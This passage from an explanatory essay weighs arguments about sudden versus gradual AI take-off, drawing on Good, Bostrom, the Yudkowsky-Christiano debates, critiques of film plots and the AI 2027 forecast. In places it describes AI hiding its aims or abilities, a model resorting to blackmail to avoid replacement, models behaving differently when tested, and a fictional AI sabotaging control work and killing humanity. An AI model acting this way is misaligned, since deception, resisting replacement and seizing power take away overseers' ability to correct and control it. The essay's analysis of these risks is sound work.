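# Sudden or gradual AI take-off: the arguments from fiction, the history of technology and engineering

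## What fast, slow, sudden and gradual take-off mean

AI take-off is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Nobody has yet watched a take-off from start to finish, so people have to argue about its course from theory and precedent. Some expect a sudden leap, perhaps within days or hours, from a world that still looks fairly ordinary. Others expect a very steep but continuous climb, in which weaker systems transform the economy well before the strongest ones appear. Much of the interest in the question comes from safety, because engineers mostly learn to make machines safe by building them, watching them fail and fixing them, and a leap might leave no time for that.

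In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still count the speed of take-off among the main points that divide AI forecasters. They trace part of the disagreement in the field to people using the same word for different things, but find that much of it remains even when everyone adopts the same definitions. It helps to clear up the terms for take-off early, because "slow" has at least three meanings in this literature, one of which describes change faster than any in economic history.

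### From Good's argument to Christiano's test

The idea is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) reproduces in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how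 to keep it under control". Some quotations omit this condition, but Vinge (1993) gives the sentence in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

Good's loop is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. His steps imply that AI would keep improving, but not how quickly. If each machine needs ten years to design its successor, the explosion would continue beyond the lifetimes of the people who started it, but if the second machine needs only a week, it could be over within months. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. He was wrong about that, but a late start tells us nothing about how fast AI would improve afterwards.

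In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified take-offs by how long they last. A fast take-off lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or longer. The classes differ in what people could do during the take-off. Over decades, governments can set up new institutions and see whether they work, but a take-off of a few days might be over before anyone outside the laboratory noticed it.

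Other writers divide the scale differently. *AI Takeoff*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, counts anything that takes years or decades as a "soft" take-off, so a three-year take-off is soft by its definition and moderate by Bostrom's. Writers also differ on when a take-off starts. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's period ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, so the two could give very different lengths for the same course of events while agreeing on what happened.

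Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped to develop the method of training AI from human feedback, proposed in 2018 to measure take-off speed by economic growth instead. Scott Alexander explains the proposal in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Take-off is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. It is fast if no such four-year doubling comes first. The two intervals must not overlap, because in a growing economy any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year stretch in which it at least doubles, so every take-off would count as slow.

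World output now grows a little under 3 per cent a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year would require 100 per cent. In the long boom after the Second World War, the world economy took around fifteen years to double, and China, growing at about 10 per cent a year, took seven. Christiano's slow take-off includes four years in which the whole world grows nearly twice as fast as China did in its boom, before growth becomes much faster still. This is slow only compared with a fast take-off, in which growth goes from ordinary rates to 100 per cent with no comparable stage in between. Christiano stressed that such a slow take-off means more upheaval before superintelligence arrives.

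Output is a convenient measure because statisticians already collect it, but it can mislead. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes the simplest objection, that AI may improve without any jump and still be too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output until late. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and quadruples every year, while the rest of the economy stays the same size. After about four and a half years, when AI produces half as much as the rest of the economy, total output begins a one-year doubling, having grown by only 50 per cent or so in the previous four years. By Christiano's test that is a fast take-off, even though AI output grew at the same rate throughout.

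Daniel Kokotajlo raises a different objection in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that people may lose the ability to steer the outcome well before growth picks up, in which case the growth figures would come too late to be useful.

### Length, jumps and second chances

People debating the "speed" of take-off have often argued about three separate questions: how long it lasts, whether progress jumps suddenly, and whether anyone could recover from a serious failure during it.

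Two invented curves show the difference between how long a take-off lasts and whether it is sudden. Both use a scale of AI ability on which human level is 100 and superintelligence is 10,000. On the first curve, the score rises steadily by a little over 9 per cent a week, the same rate as the year before, and reaches 10,000 in twelve months. On the second, it rises by about 12 per cent a year for twenty years, except that in one week of the tenth year a new design multiplies it by ten. That week brings about twenty years of progress at the earlier rate. A single jump equal to many years of earlier progress is called a discontinuity. So the one-year take-off is gradual although it is short, and the twenty-year take-off contains a sudden jump although Bostrom would class it as slow.

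Whether progress is discontinuous also depends on the measure used. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ starts at a tenth of a point and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. People living through this would see little happen and then a sudden transformation, even though the AI's IQ grew at the same rate throughout.

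Neither the length of a take-off nor its smoothness determines whether people could correct a mistake. Suppose that on the one-year curve a system misbehaves in March, and its makers need six months to find out why and rebuild it. By September the leading systems score ten times higher, and the repair may not work on them. On the twenty-year curve, people have nine quiet years to practise correcting mistakes. But if the system that emerges from the jump is the first one able to do irreversible harm, they will have practised only on systems with a tenth of its score, and the remaining ten years won't help if its first failure leaves people no chance to correct it.

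The first critical try is the first time a system able to cause irrecoverable harm operates under conditions where it could do so. Any take-off that produces such a system has a first critical try, whether it is fast or slow, sudden or gradual. Take-offs differ in how closely the earlier, harmless tries resembled the critical one, and in whether people had time to learn from them.

The shape of take-off still affects how to prepare for it. Astral Codex Ten argues that in a slow take-off, researchers can test systems slightly below human level and governments have time to react, but many companies and states influence the outcome at once and nobody really controls it. In a fast one, whoever builds the first such system may control everything that follows, and must have solved the safety problem beforehand, without trial and error. It is far from obvious which is better. A plan for a sudden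 take-off may assume political and technical conditions that a slow take-off would already have replaced.

### What Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano expected

The dispute took its present form in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. As Dai and Crowley recount in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the main parties were Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They also debated in person in June 2011. They used the word "foom", which imitates the sound of an explosion, for AI that improves itself to superintelligence in one rush.

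Hanson expected AI to arrive as industry had, through many inventions by many people over decades, each making others possible, with no single moment of arrival. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, sided with him at Econlib (2013). Caplan doubted that superintelligence would come at all, but thought that if it did, it would come gradually and from many places, with no "dramatic first-mover advantage". Hanson also thought that the first human-level machines would be copies of scanned human brains. That prediction looks much less plausible now, since machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning, but his economic argument does not depend on it.

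Yudkowsky thought the transition could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared ordinary progress to a steady investment in a bond, and self-improving AI to an investor who puts the returns back into more bonds. He argued that such a loop should either peter out or keep accelerating. AI would improve at a pace humans could follow only in a narrow "keyhole" between those outcomes, and he saw no reason to expect that.

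Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate the path. A reader objected in the comments that he therefore could not justify calling the middle of the range unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of the gap an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing exactly where the asteroid will go. The logic is fair, but it assumes that human pace is a small target. The same reader pointed out that AI would at first depend on human programmers and on an economy that makes its parts, which might hold it near human pace for the first year or decade. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is still about how long that dependence would last.

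By 2018 Christiano had become the leading gradualist. He argued that before anyone builds something remarkable, someone can usually build a slightly worse version, which is usually still worth a great deal. If many competitors are looking for it, one of them will build and sell it. Very powerful AI will therefore come before incredibly powerful AI, and the world will already be in turmoil when the latter appears. Christiano conceded that nuclear weapons were a large exception, and according to Astral Codex Ten, he gave a fast take-off about a one in three chance.

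Yudkowsky answered him in September 2021, first in running comments on the 2018 essay and then in a long online chat between the two. He granted that one can always look back and find an earlier system with most of an invention's ideas, but said that it may have had almost none of the effect. For example, nobody before Bitcoin ran a currency with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He gave two further reasons why AI might advance smoothly in the laboratory with little visible effect outside it. Regulators may keep useful systems off the market for years, so that a self-driving car could be ready but still illegal when the decisive system arrives. An AI with aims of its own might also hide its abilities until it no longer needs to.

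Christiano asked for a measure. He said he would predict gradual progress in the money people pay for AI, the jobs it does and its score on any existing test. Yudkowsky thought none of these showed what mattered, but he couldn't name a measure that did. A smooth trend can be real and still give no warning if the dangerous abilities appear at unknown points along it. But without a measure, a claim that progress will be sudden is very hard to check.

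In the years before take-off, Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then somewhat better ones, and the same progression in one industry after another, with investment climbing into the hundreds of billions of dollars and beyond. He expected AI to make AI research markedly faster before taking it over. Once AI matched people, he thought its impact would take about a year to double, compared with weeks in a fast take-off. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay close to its usual trend until the end. He allowed for impressive products in lightly regulated parts of the economy and growing unease among researchers. But he thought the system that ended the old world could be a strange prototype, developed away from where most of the money was going, with no predecessor that had done anything comparable.

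These forecasts agree for most of the period they cover, so Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding something to bet on. After some months they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where Yudkowsky thought an early AI win somewhat likelier than Christiano did. AI systems reached gold-medal scores there in July 2025, but the date of one result in one competition is little evidence of whether progress is sudden or gradual overall. Because Yudkowsky's view allows for years of steady progress, such years are not evidence for or against it. Christiano's view rules out more, so it is easier to refute. It would be heavily undermined if a cheap, obscure project went suddenly from no value to enormous value in a field crowded with well-funded rivals.

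Because they could test so little directly, both men kept returning to comparisons. Alexander calls this by an old name, "reference class tennis". One side cites the Industrial Revolution, the other answers with the atomic bomb, and the exchange can continue for as long as there are things to compare AI with. Christiano preferred chess programs, ships and computers, which improved steadily. Yudkowsky preferred the Wright brothers' aeroplane, AlphaGo (the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go) and the short evolutionary step from apes to humans.

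The precedents in this dispute come from stories, history and engineering. Films and written scenarios have given many people their first picture of a take-off, but a plot needs a crisis and a real take-off may not involve one. Past technologies, and older transitions in evolution and the economy, give some idea of how often progress jumps and under what conditions. Engineering practice bears on whether people can recover from failures. Aircraft builders could learn from crashes, but the builders of a space probe may get one launch and no chance to repair the probe afterwards.

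## Science fiction films: is sudden catastrophe a storytelling convention?

Many films about artificial intelligence take place in a world much like the audience's own, except for one astonishing machine. Rodney Brooks (2017), a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks some serious forecasts of AI have the same flaw, and calls them "Hollywood scenarios". A single change makes sense in a film about aliens, who could arrive at any time. But new technologies develop alongside one another, so a society able to build a humanlike robot would differ from ours in many other ways.

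Some science fiction films put advanced robots in a world where other technology hasn't changed. In *Bicentennial Man* (1999), a robot serves breakfast to a man who is reading a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner* (1982), a detective uses a pay phone to call a robot that he can barely tell from a woman. Brooks thinks that people who fear a hostile superintelligence make the same mistake as the screenwriters. Before anyone built a machine able and willing to get rid of humanity, he argues, somebody would have built a less intelligent and less belligerent one, and before that, machines that were merely grumpy, annoying or arrogant. People would gain experience with each of them and adjust both the machines and their own surroundings. Brooks accepts that there may be difficulties along the way, but he doesn't think they would come as a shock.

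The journalist Timothy B. Lee developed the comparison in Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (2024). His main example is *The Imitation Game* (2014), about Alan Turing's work on German codes in the Second World War. In the film, Turing realises in a bar that German messages often repeat stock phrases, races back to his machine and breaks the code within three minutes. Codebreakers already knew well how to use such phrases, and Turing and his colleagues spent months reducing the time it took to read a message. The film also gives Turing a team of about six, who seem to design, build and run the machine alone. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Hundreds more built the machines in several factories, and by the end of the war hundreds of women were operating dozens of them.

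Lee thinks Bostrom's account of a fast take-off resembles the bar scene, because it includes a moment when an AI becomes able to redesign itself and quickly reaches superintelligence. He points out that AI had already begun helping to build AI by 2024, and no such moment had occurred. In Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 model, he counted more than 30 uses of Llama models to filter or write training data. The project still needed far more people than its predecessor. The paper credits 736 people, compared with about 170 for Llama 2.

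He also thinks forecasters borrow the lone hero from films when they imagine a single AI taking over the world. A company that trains a powerful model will normally run many separate copies for many customers, so people threatened by one copy could ask another for help. Similarly, a human chess player loses to the best software but has a much fairer chance if she can use strong software herself.

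The psychologist Steven Pinker traces the plots back further. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he describes an older storyline, found in Frankenstein and the Golem, in which a creature turns on its maker. A newer one follows the genie and King Midas, whose wishes come true too literally. In its modern form, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. Pinker thinks such stories refute themselves. They require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to hand it control untested, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what its makers meant. His later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), adds Prometheus, Pandora and Faust to the earlier versions of these plots. He objects there that technological prophets ignore the laws, norms and institutions through which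 societies notice harm and respond to it.

Pinker's point about the machine's stupidity is hard to reconcile with another of his arguments. He insists that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", so a very intelligent machine need not want to dominate anybody. By the same reasoning, a machine could understand what people meant and still not want to act on it, just as King Midas's god may have known exactly what Midas wanted and still granted his wish literally.

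### Why resemblance to fiction proves little

It is a genetic fallacy to argue that a sudden take-off is probably false because it sounds like a film. The fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on whether machines can design better machines, so films about it make the argument neither stronger nor weaker. Lee himself rejects this crude form of the criticism, noting that self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago and that people now use both.

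If someone expects a sudden take-off only because of films they have seen, realising this removes their reason for the belief. They should return to what they would have thought without the films, but the realisation gives them no reason to think a sudden take-off less likely than that.

A better criticism is that a plot has room for only a few characters and one main invention, so screenwriters drop the rival companies, the earlier models, the regulators and the engineers who spend a year on repairs. A forecast that omits them too deserves less credence if they would have made a difference, which readers can check by adding each one back and seeing whether the ending changes.

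Brooks would restore the weaker machines that films leave out. This would certainly change the start of the story, because people would have lived with weaker AI for years before they met superintelligence. Whether it would change the ending depends on how closely the faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. People would get useful warning from a machine that was openly hostile, but very little from one that behaved well until it was strong enough to do otherwise.

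Lee's many copies of an AI would help the defenders if they were as capable as the attacker and did not share its faults. But copies of one model have had the same training, so a fault in one is probably in all of them. A company might also keep its strongest model for itself, as the leading laboratories have done with some of theirs in 2026. Lee thought this unlikely because the world has far more computing power than one copy could use efficiently. That is a good reason to run many copies, but the company could own them all.

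The institutions Pinker describes need time to act, and a take-off lasting a week would not give them enough. They could step in during a take-off only if it were slow, so it would be circular to argue that their intervention makes a fast one unlikely. Their work in the years before a take-off is still relevant, and a forecast that begins with an unregulated laboratory in an unsuspecting world omits it.

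A story makes an AI take-off too fast if it leaves out the time needed to manufacture new chips. Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent AI that instantly thinks up a faster chip but then has to have it made. Chip factories need imported materials, special equipment and a great deal of energy, all of which take time to obtain. This delay applies only to improvements that need new hardware, not to better ways of using existing chips.

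None of this checking is possible if people answer every obstacle by saying that a superintelligence would be clever enough to get round it. Brooks calls this imagining magic. He pictures Isaac Newton with an iPhone. Because it already does so much that Newton can't explain, he might suppose that it could run for ever without recharging or turn lead into gold. Brooks uses the example against people who credit future AI with unlimited power. But people who don't understand a technology can easily underrate it too, and Brooks also asks whether Newton would have guessed that the phone would let him talk to anyone in the world.

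### Chains of events and alternative routes

A film follows one course of events, and each scene usually depends on the one before. When a forecast has this form, adding detail makes it less likely to come true but often more convincing. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. People regularly judge otherwise, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy.

In an experiment reported in a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about the year ahead. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would break off relations. The second group's average estimate was more than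 three times as high, even though relations could also have broken down for other reasons. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the breakdown easier to picture.

Consider a story of AI catastrophe with eight steps:

1. A laboratory builds an AI that is as good at AI research as its staff.
2. The AI finds ways to improve itself without new hardware.
3. Each improvement makes the next one easier.
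4. Nobody pauses the work.
5. The AI's aims differ from those its makers intended.
6. It hides this from them.
7. It gains the means to act in the physical world.
8. Nobody, human or machine, manages to stop it.

A story can be unlikely even when every step in it is likely. If each of eight steps has an 80 per cent chance, given that all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the power of eight, or about 17 per cent.

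The phrase "given that all the earlier ones have happened" matters because an AI that has already improved itself greatly is more likely to be good at hiding its aims, and so less likely to provoke a pause. If the first step has an 80 per cent chance and each of the other seven has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight happening rises to about 56 per cent. A critic can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability.

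Some of the steps may also be unnecessary. The catastrophe can still happen if step six fails, for instance because a company under commercial pressure releases a system it knows is faulty. An outcome that can come about by several routes can be likely even when each route is unlikely. If there are five independent routes, each with a 17 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that all five fail is 0.83 to the fifth power, or about 40 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60 per cent.

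That figure falls if the routes share a premise. Suppose all five require AI to be capable of far exceeding human ability, and that this has an even chance of being true. Each route could still have a 17 per cent chance overall if it has a 34 per cent chance when the premise holds and none when it doesn't. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 44 per cent, because all five fail whenever the premise is false.

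If the outcome can't happen without a particular step, that step belongs in the chain, and its uncertainty lowers the total probability. If the outcome could happen some other way, the estimate has to include those other ways too. Critics of detailed written scenarios such as AI 2027 or the story of Sable are right that events will almost certainly not unfold as described, but this is true of any detailed scenario, and we learn little from it about how likely the general kind of outcome is.

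Bostrom's 2002 paper on threats to human survival, *Existential Risks*, has examples of both forms. One method he recommends is to estimate the probability of each kind of disaster, add them up and subtract the total from one. This treats the disasters as alternatives, and simple addition is correct only if no two of them can happen together. Five at 17 per cent each would add up to 85 per cent, whereas the independent routes above gave 60. In an appendix he sets out a chain of reasoning, with eleven links, about how competition among machines and uploaded minds might eliminate the activities that people value. He calls it a "suggestive narrative" and says it is not a rigorous proof. Several of the links are close to certain, such as the observation that human evolution is slow because human generations are long, so the argument has fewer than eleven seriously doubtful steps.

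The sceptics' arguments also depend on several steps all happening. Brooks expects people to adapt, but this requires weaker machines to come first, their faults to become apparent, people to draw the right lessons, and those lessons to hold for stronger machines. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance of all four is about 41 per cent. A good outcome may also have several routes, but a fair comparison counts the steps in both sides' arguments.

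### Whether fiction makes sudden defeat seem too likely or too unlikely

Brooks and Lee assume that films have made people too ready to believe in sudden catastrophe. Bostrom had suggested almost the opposite fifteen years before Brooks's essay. He wrote that if people judge what is realistic partly by the stories they know, they will overrate futures that make a good plot, which he called the good-story bias. Nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning and nothing replaces it, because they would be no fun to watch. Films about heroes who beat back monsters or robot soldiers are common, though the events in them may be much less likely. Bostrom concluded that people should give somewhat less credence to exciting possibilities and more to boring ones, and that this might raise their estimate of the total risk of extinction.

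In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) writes that when he tried to talk about advanced AI, more than half the time people answered by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They didn't believe the stories, he wrote, but they treated them like historical cases. He admits to having done the same. Somebody had cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had advanced technology but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his equipment, then noticed that he was using fictional events to defend a theory.

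His main argument is that a storyteller can't divide probability among several outcomes. A forecaster may give one possibility 30 per cent and another 45 per cent, but a novelist has to give the hero one particular weapon. He also makes the argument in terms of information, where each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. Something as specific as the plot of *The Matrix* might be one of 2^100 possibilities (about 10^30), and narrowing these down to four takes 98 bits of evidence. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped nearly all of the evidence needed and is discussing only the last two bits.

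He also thinks *The Matrix* suggests the wrong kind of contest, in which robot armies win after a long struggle. He thinks a superintelligence would be more likely to win at once, with technology its victims had never seen. But his argument about specific plots also applies to instant defeat, which is one of very many possibilities and needs evidence beyond its rarity in films.

The good-story bias also can't settle whether take-off would be sudden or gradual. Sudden extinction and twenty years of software updates, product recalls and committee hearings would both make dull films. If people should give more credence to boring futures, they should give more to both of these and less to robot wars and last-minute rescues. Correcting for the bias doesn't show how to divide the extra credence between sudden extinction and gradual change, and Yudkowsky and Brooks disagree mostly about that division.

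### What AI fiction contains

Both sides make checkable claims about fiction. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works about intelligent machines, including some non-fiction, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
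| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI that fulfils desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against people |

Only the fear of uprising matches the plots that Brooks and Lee object to. People could become idle, lonely or unnecessary over several generations, as they do in the film *WALL·E* (2008). Sudden revolt is therefore one theme among several, although it may well be the most famous. The survey can't establish how common sudden catastrophe is, because its categories describe what people hope for and fear, not how fast it happens. The categories also come from a limited set of cultures. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) describes them as a framework for English-language Western narratives.

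Individual works fit neither side's account very well. *Blade Runner* has a pay phone, but it also has flying cars, colonies on other planets and a history of trouble with its robots. The authorities banned the robots from Earth after a mutiny in one of the colonies, police use a test to detect them, and the manufacturer has limited their lives to four years as a safety measure. These are the earlier incidents and countermeasures that Brooks says films leave out. *Bicentennial Man* covers two hundred years and contains no catastrophe. The newspaper and the pay phone show that screenwriters are poor at predicting details, which is a less serious fault than changing only one thing about the world.

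*Terminator 2* (1991) comes closer to what Brooks describes, and it has an actual take-off. The military computer system Skynet goes into operation on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware twenty-five days later. But lesser machines come first. The same company's computers have already been flying bombers without crews, with a perfect record, which is why the government trusts Skynet with nuclear weapons. The plot therefore includes the years of experience that Brooks expects, but that experience leads people to trust Skynet when they shouldn't.

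The aftermath of Skynet's attack in the *Terminator* series supports Bostrom, because a complete victory on the first day would have ended the story. The attack kills three billion people, and KQED notes in a survey of AI films that the survivors' war against the machines continues through six films and a television series.

But other writers have told such stories without a long war. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States puts its missiles under the control of a computer, which joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and rules the world by threatening to launch them. Every attempt to stop it fails. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", factories sell artificial workers for years, until people have stopped working and even having children. Then the robots revolt and kill everyone but one man. A long, gradual build-up could just as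 well end in near-extinction in reality.

### Brooks's and Lee's predictions in 2026

Sceptics who criticise others' forecasts have also made their own, and by late 2026 several can be checked. Brooks wrote in September 2017 that no program could understand one page of code as well as a student a month into a first programming course. Nine years later, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In his annual review of his forecasts, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) grants that coding assistants have made "real progress", though in a field he considers narrow.

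His dated predictions of January 2018 did better. He had said that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would be widely recognised between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody would already have published the key work. Large language models met both conditions, although he admits that he had no idea what the next big thing would be. He was, if anything, too hopeful about robots. In a further review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) found no robot that could carry a parcel from a van to the inside of a front door or reliably help an elderly person out of bed.

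Brooks attributes the pattern to people confusing several speeds. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks writes that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid demonstration, software typically takes twenty years or more to come into mass use, and a technology needs over fifty years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. Hype moves much faster than any of these. When a reader asked whether generative AI might be shortening the cycles, Brooks answered that people always want to believe their own time is different.

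He may be right about the whole economy, but his figure for software already looks doubtful. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its launch. Chatting with a program is much easier than rebuilding a business around it, though.

Brooks's long time scales describe how fast people adopt a technology, whereas take-off concerns how fast its abilities grow. He is much less of a gradualist about abilities than his reputation suggests. He describes a "gold rush" after a breakthrough, when major improvements appear about every six months. In 2017 he called the success of deep learning an isolated event that nobody had foreseen, and he allowed that other neglected ideas might bring a sudden jump in performance. Someone who expects a jump in ability followed by slow adoption could accept nearly all of this.

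Brooks's prediction that lesser misbehaving machines would come first has held up well. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some users, and within days the company limited the length of conversations. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left driverless Waymo taxis blocking junctions. Many had asked remote staff to confirm what to do at unlit traffic lights, and the staff couldn't keep up. Waymo said it would change the software. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a test where engineers at an invented company planned to replace it. People found all of these problems before any system was strong enough to do irreversible harm. The Anthropic case is the most relevant to a take-off but also the hardest to learn from, because newer models often recognise that they are being tested, which makes their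 good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

Lee wrote in August 2024 that AI agents might write 80, 90 or 95 per cent of the code for new AI models "in a few years", with no clear moment when they took over from programmers. It took about two years, and the takeover was as hard to date as he predicted. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

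Lee expected no sudden rise in productivity even if AI did take over completely, because it would already be doing most of the work. One of his readers objected that self-improvement becomes the dominant force only once the last human bottlenecks have gone. Arithmetic supports the objection. If people do a twentieth of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest instantly, the whole job goes at most twenty times as fast. Automating the last twentieth removes that limit. A smooth handover so far could therefore still end in a sharp acceleration, though other limits, such as the supply of chips, would remain.

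Lee's predictions about what people would let AI do have fared worse. He argued that there was little reason to give AI systems broad freedom to act, and he was reassured that ChatGPT started afresh with every conversation. A scientific chatbot might conceivably suggest breaking into someone else's data centre to finish an experiment sooner, he wrote, but nobody would have reason to give it the power to do so. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that systems which act for themselves would beat those that wait for a person's approval. Lee replied that people could keep the large decisions and leave the small ones to the machine, as a passenger chooses the destination and the car steers. ChatGPT now remembers past conversations, and companies sell agents that work for hours with access to their customers' files, accounts and passwords.

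## Written scenarios: AI 2027 and the story of Sable

A written scenario can include details that would spoil a film, such as dates, revenue figures and a statement of how likely its authors think it is. AI 2027, which a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has all three. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more readable. Five months later, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a long story about a fictional AI called Sable. Humanity dies out in the Sable story and almost dies out in one of AI 2027's two endings, but only AI 2027 gives a timetable that readers can check.

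### How the authors built AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that get steadily better at programming during 2025 and 2026. Early in 2027 they are close to doing all of the company's coding, and China steals a copy. The AI then takes over the rest of AI research, and by December it is superintelligent. Staff find signs that it is sabotaging work meant to keep it under control. Someone leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company races on, the AI comes to run the economy and much of the government, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company spends a few months moving to a safer design, and the resulting AI does what people want.

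AI 2027 extends existing trends to an AI that codes better than the best human engineers, then estimates how quickly such an AI could speed up the research leading to superintelligence. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that he had a first draft of the story in early 2024, with a timetable close to Kokotajlo's best guess at the time. The detailed forecasts of coding and take-off mostly came later. By then, moving the story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting, so the forecasts served mainly to explain the reasoning behind it.

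For the first step, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. An AI's horizon is normally the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes in half of its attempts. *Timelines Forecast* instead requires success four times out of five. By that standard, a leading AI of March 2025 had a horizon of 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon was doubling about every four and a half months. They wanted to know when it would be long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, thirty times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run thirty copies for every engineer it employs. Jurkovic thought a horizon of about six weeks of work would be enough, while Lifland's central estimate was ten years of work.

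The answer depends heavily on whether the doublings speed up. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years, at 2,000 hours a year, takes a little over 16 doublings. At a constant four and a half months each, they last about six years, until the spring of 2031. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, they last about three years. The horizon then becomes infinite at the end of 2028, because infinitely many doublings take only 45 months in total (4.5 months divided by 0.1). Lifland gave each of these patterns a 45 per cent chance and a slowdown 10 per cent. The full model also allowed for costs and for AI's own help with research.

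Lifland expects a speed-up because going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills, while going from hundred-year to five-hundred-year projects requires few. He also argues that an AI better than people at everything would have an infinite horizon, so the curve must bend upwards at some point. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the curve will bend, and he set the rate partly by intuition.

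Lifland and Jurkovic tried a second method. They estimated when AI would reach top scores on a set of research engineering tests, then added the months needed to close the remaining gaps, such as working in very large bodies of code or from vague instructions. Lifland's median by this method was 2028, but three professional forecasters who used it arrived at 2032. For the second step of the argument, from automated coding to superintelligence, AI 2027 describes a year or less as plausible.

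The central estimates behind *AI 2027* were later than 2027. By the time the story came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches people at everything had slipped to 2028, and Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

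### A take-off in months without a single leap

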